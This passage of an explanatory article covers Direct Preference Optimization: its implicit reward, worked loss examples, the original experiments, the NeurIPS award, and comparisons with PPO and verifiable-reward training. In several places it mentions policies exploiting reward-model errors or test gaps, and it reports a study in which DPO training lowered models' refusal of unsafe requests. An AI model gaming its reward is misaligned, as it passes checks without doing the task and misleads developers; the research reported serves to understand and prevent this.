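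The team traced the weakness to the implicit reward model's dependence on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of another response with the same meaning but different tokens unchanged, or even lower it. They also ruled out the explanation that an implicit reward model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. In a test on routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, yet it could not produce any valid routes. The DPO paper's subtitle is mathematically right, but the reward model that DPO training produces is often not the best one a developer could get from the same data.

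### A worked example

Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the paper's default, it might give the preferred response in a pair a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, so it is more likely to write the worse answer. The reference model gives the same log-probabilities, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin between the implicit rewards is therefore zero too, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$, which corresponds to giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

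After some training, the preferred response has risen to −19 and the rejected one has fallen to −21. The implicit rewards are

$$0.1 \times (-19 + 20) = 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (-21 + 18) = -0.3$$

The margin is 0.4, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.51$. The policy now implies a 60% chance that a judge would choose the preferred response.

The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the weights, shows where the pressure falls:

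$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \right]$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. In the example, it starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.40 once the margin reaches 0.4. A pair ranked wrongly by 2 points would have a weight of 0.88, and one ranked correctly by 3 points only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method without this weighting, and it produced mostly meaningless text on summaries and dialogue.

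Real training often goes less well for DPO than this example. The loss depends only on the margin, which would also be 0.4 if the preferred response fell from −20 to −22 while the rejected one fell from −18 to −24. Many researchers have seen both probabilities fall like this, as Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) recount in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be ones that nobody has judged.

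Pipano and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that the same loss also follows from a faulty objective, in which the KL penalty covers only responses that appear in the training data. Under that objective, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts every response in the data, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its original probability. The loss alone therefore cannot prevent this outcome, even though DPO's derivation began with a penalty on all responses, but the proof does not show that ordinary DPO training ends up there. They propose replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance that does not reward this kind of shrinking.

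### The experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, the policy was GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, and it had to continue the first few words of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. The team used an existing sentiment classifier instead of human judges to pick the better of two continuations for each preference pair. They also used it to measure the true reward of the trained policies, which is impossible when the reward depends on people's unstated preferences.

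A policy can get more reward by drifting further from the reference model, so the fair comparison is how much reward it gets for a given KL divergence. Direct Preference Optimization measures both quantities every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's true scores instead of scores from a learned reward model. Since that version's reward had no errors, its shortfall must have come from the optimization. This is the cleanest of the three experiments, though completing a film review with positive sentiment is a very simple task.

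The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and human preferences collected by Stiennon's team. A judge compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's results fell to the level of GPT-J without any fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. Both policies then summarized news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO 26%. The gap is encouraging because PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use.

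In the third task, the policy had to answer a single request from a user. The team used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic in which people had marked the better of two replies. The comparison with RLHF is weak here because the team could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available model trained with PPO on the same data beat untuned Pythia. As a rough substitute, they generated 128 answers to each request with a fine-tuned model and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO matched or slightly beat this procedure, which requires a great deal of computation. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method that improved on the replies people had marked as better in the data.

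### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, judged the summaries and dialogue by choosing the better of two responses shown in random order. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but the results are reliable only to the extent that GPT-4 agrees with human judgments. To check this agreement, the team asked 25 volunteers, mostly science and engineering students at Stanford, to compare summaries too. Each row below shows how often a judge preferred a method's summaries to those of PPO at temperature 0.

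| Method | GPT-4, simple prompt (%) | GPT-4, prompt that also asks for concision (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47 | 54 | 58 |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27 | 32 | 43 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13 | 12 | 17 |

When GPT-4 compared summaries from DPO and PPO, it agreed with the volunteers 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, while the volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as good as another person at judging single pairs. But it put DPO slightly behind PPO with the simple prompt and slightly ahead with the other. The team found that the simple prompt made GPT-4 favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, so they used the other prompt for their main results on summaries. That choice is reasonable, since it brought GPT-4 closer to the volunteers, but the reversal shows that a few words in the judge's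 instructions can change which method ranks higher when the two are close.

The human figure is the better evidence. It rests on 272 judgements, many of them two people's verdicts on the same pair, so the margin of error is at least 6 points either way. The volunteers probably preferred DPO, but by an uncertain amount. This supports the claim that DPO is about as good as PPO on this task, but is too weak to show that it is clearly better.

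In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "improves" response quality in summaries and dialogue, but in the online version they wrote "matches or improves". The online wording fits the evidence better, especially for dialogue, where they had no working PPO model to improve on.

The DPO paper tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. It also left open whether DPO would generalize as well as a policy trained on an explicit reward, and whether it too would eventually over-optimize, as had happened with Stiennon's summaries. Experiments on three fairly narrow tasks could not settle these questions. The abstract advertises training without "significant hyperparameter tuning", but by Lambert's account it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find the data and settings that made DPO work.

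### The award

NeurIPS (2023) announced on 11 December 2023 that DPO was one of two runners-up for the outstanding paper award in the main track. The conference had accepted 3,540 papers. According to NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2023), 322 of them were in a separate datasets and benchmarks track with its own prizes, so DPO competed among the other 3,218, which were chosen from 12,343 submissions.

Two papers placed above DPO. One was Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's critique of emergent abilities. The other, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, was about differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single item in its training data. It showed how to test such guarantees by training one model instead of hundreds. The other runner-up, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, showed that training on the same text up to four times is nearly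 as good as training on new text.

In 2020 the awards committee published its criteria and briefly explained why GPT-3 won. For 2023 Globerson and colleagues published only the abstracts of the winning papers, so the committee's reasons for choosing DPO are unknown. Judged by the 2020 criteria, DPO has two strengths that GPT-3 lacked. Its derivation explains why the method should work, and a university group could afford to repeat its experiments. DPO presented much less evidence than GPT-3, which may be why it came second, but that is a guess.

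Chelsea Finn, one of DPO's six authors, also sat on the six-member main-track awards committee. Globerson and colleagues wrote that the decision process took conflicts of interest into account, but did not say how, or whether Finn stood aside when the others discussed DPO. Nothing suggests that the committee acted improperly, but the announcement could have removed the doubt by explaining this in one more sentence.

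## Does DPO do the same job as RLHF, and which is used now?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF's own objective. In theory, the two methods produce the same model if the policy can be any probability distribution and the preference data are plentiful and cover every response. Neither condition holds for a real language model, and only experiments can show how much that matters in practice.

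### Where the equivalence breaks

A network with 8 billion weights cannot set the probability of every possible response separately, because changing the weights to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses how this affects DPO. Each setting of the weights corresponds to one implicit reward function, so the network can express only a limited family of rewards. If the true reward behind people's choices belongs to that family, DPO recovers it, along with the policy that RLHF would have produced. Otherwise, DPO finds the reward in the family that best fits the comparisons in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

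Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, A usually wins, so DPO raises θ until A's implicit reward is about 1 higher than C's. With β at 0.1, θ ends up near 10, A gets almost all the probability, and the average reward is slightly below 1. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ, favouring B, and reach an average reward close to 2. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have favoured B too.

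DPO has unlimited data and perfect optimization in this example, so its failure isn't due to too little data or poor optimization. But the example assumes that RLHF has an accurate reward model, which favors RLHF because a real reward model is a limited network too. The general proofs also assume a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. They show that the two methods can give different results, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

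The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number $\delta$ and adds it to the implicit reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

Near the reference model, many different rewards lead to the same RLHF policy. A penalty confines the $\delta$s to differences between such rewards, so they can absorb, without distorting the policy, the part of the true reward that the network cannot express. Gopalan and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, started at 25.4%. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the exam itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These are large gains over DPO, but the team did not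 run RLHF, so the results do not show that AuxDPO reaches the policy it aims for.

### When both methods favour the wrong answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, drew attention to the reference model. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy implies that

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

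The left side is the policy's log-odds, which are positive when the policy is more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's log-odds are −10 and the preferred response has a reward 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, that difference adds only 5, so the optimal policy has log-odds of −5 and is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response. A preferred response that is just a sentence longer can easily have log-odds of −10, because log-probabilities add up over tokens.

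Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue "fundamentally different objectives" in such cases, but their equations support a milder conclusion. A reward gap of 0.5 means that judges choose the preferred response 62% of the time. Given many judgements of this pair, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit margin is also 0.5, which again puts the log-odds at −5. Both methods therefore lead to the same policy, which still makes the preferred response less likely than the other. This is a useful warning about weak reference models, but it applies to RLHF as much as to DPO.

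Their remedy raises the margin that the preferred response has to reach. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, a Llama 3 model trained this way won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.9% with DPO. The same experiment is a sobering test of DPO's better-known variants:

- IPO replaces the loss with one that aims for a fixed margin, and won 26.9%.
- KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs, and won 23.1%.
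- ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. It won 21.7%.
- SimPO also drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, so that length matters less. It won 30.0%, the only one of the four to beat DPO.

The margins of error are around 2 points, so SimPO's lead could be chance.

### A falling loss and a less likely answer

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. A small drop in log-probability can be a large drop in probability. If a preferred response's log-probability goes from −20 to −22, the response becomes about seven times less likely.

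Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and asked where the lost probability goes. They began with a very simple task, responding to a statement with one token of agreement or disagreement. They fine-tuned small open models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

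To pick a token, a language model compares a vector that represents the text so far with a vector for each token, and gives a high probability to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. Training on this pair pushes the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning. What remains can point towards "Yes" and make it more likely.

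The same thing happened with whole responses, where it made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. The team took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. For each request they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than an answer. For over 70% of requests both responses were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to choose between them. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

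Razin and colleagues then devised a score for how similarly the network represents two responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The researchers note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement must frequently be harmless, with the probability going to other good answers. Displacement is most worrying when the two responses are nearly alike and the alternative is dangerous.

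### DPO against PPO

Two teams ran controlled comparisons in 2024, and both found PPO ahead, though by very different amounts. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic conversations that the DPO paper had used. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's answers won 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's won 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of them after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, when much of its output was meaningless code.

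A score of zero means that training collapsed, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO could do with better settings. The programming test also favoured PPO because its reward came from running the code against test cases, not from a learned reward model with errors that PPO could exploit. But PPO needed careful setup. On the introductory problems of another programming set, the team's basic version of PPO cut the score from 38.6% to 18.0%. The score reached 44.4% only after the team rescaled the training signal derived from the rewards, used much larger batches and gradually updated the reference model towards the policy.

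Ivison, Wang and colleagues made the more even-handed comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started from one 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and trained it with each method on the same five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks, which was 56.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
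|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversations) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. With either method, scores differed by over 6 points between the best and worst datasets. A reward model with 70 billion parameters raised PPO's best score to 62.8. PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3 8B, by 65.8 to 64.1, but changing the mix of prompts in that setup lowered PPO's score to 58.9, below the model's score before preference training.

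For many developers, a gain of 0.7 points does not justify two extra networks and the slow work of generating text throughout training. Ivison and colleagues, who recommend PPO for the best results, agree that DPO needs less computation, time and engineering. Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct, three strong open models of 2023 and early 2024, all used DPO, and so did Meta's Llama 3. The work on AuxDPO and on reference models is newer, but both teams compared their methods with DPO and its relatives, not with PPO. The 2024 results therefore remain the better evidence on how DPO compares with PPO, although they come from models that are now small and old.

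### Fresh samples

PPO's advantage may come more from the text it trains on than from its reward model or loss. During training, the policy keeps generating new responses, and the reward model scores them. If the policy becomes more likely to generate a bad response, it will soon produce that response and receive a low score. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may contain nothing like what the policy generates halfway through training.

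Xu and colleagues give an extreme example. The reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The data contain one comparison, in which A was preferred to B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability, even if the policy writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. The KL penalty in PPO rules that policy out. More generally, they proved that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be found by PPO. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of a response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

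They also tested the effect of fresh samples directly, on a dataset about safe answers. Llama 2 7B gave safe answers 41.6% of the time after basic fine-tuning and 55.4% after DPO. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. They then tried iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labeled responses. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.5%.

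This is good but not conclusive evidence that stale data caused much of DPO's trouble. Iterative DPO remained far behind PPO in helpfulness, and on programming problems it did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe brought ordinary DPO to 95.8% without any new samples, though it again reduced helpfulness. In the refusal experiment, the pairs were sampled from the models being trained, once at the start, and DPO still failed because the responses in each pair were too alike. Developers seem to need pairs whose responses are close to what the policy writes but clearly different from each other. Iterative DPO also brings back the reward model, and with it part of the expense that DPO was meant to avoid.

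### Rewards that a program can check

Since 2024, the larger change in post-training has been a move away from preference data on tasks where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and a checker compares the result with the known answer or runs tests, typically giving a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. No one has to label the model's outputs, and there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy can exploit, although it may still exploit gaps in the tests.

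Many developers run this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simplification of PPO. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

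The model must therefore sometimes succeed before it can improve. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Giving partial credit for near misses can get around this problem, but partial credit is hard to define for most real tasks.

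### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Some current recipes still use DPO as a middle stage. One example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025 with its training data and intermediate versions. Clay and colleagues ran experiments on its successive base, SFT and DPO versions, using prompts from the set its developers had assembled for RLVR.

Amazon's recipe from September 2026, described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), has no DPO stage. It takes an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then seven stages of reinforcement learning. Mathematics and science come first, followed by coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use and finally RLHF. The order mostly follows how easily a policy can game the reward. Rewards from checked answers are the hardest to game, and a reward model's scores for open-ended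 writing are the easiest, so the policy spends the least time training on those scores.

That last stage closely follows InstructGPT's, but uses GRPO instead of PPO and an openly available reward model instead of one trained for the purpose. It uses 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's conversations and ignores the human preference labels that come with them. The model's win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on Arena-Hard's creative writing requests and from 83.1% to 89.1% on its hard prompts, while the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The team also reported that with more complex prompts, the reward model could not score answers reliably, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following.

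Surveys describe a similar split between methods. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as still dominant for alignment and attributes the gains in step-by-step reasoning to checkable rewards. Most of this evidence comes from open projects, because the companies with the strongest models publish much less about their training.

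Preference pairs have also been used more narrowly, to fix a specific fault in a model. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, November 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, with 375 billion parameters, the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Two of the smaller models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, tended to get stuck repeating themselves after long training on extended tasks. The team fixed this with a brief final stage of training on preference pairs built from the models' own repetitive output.
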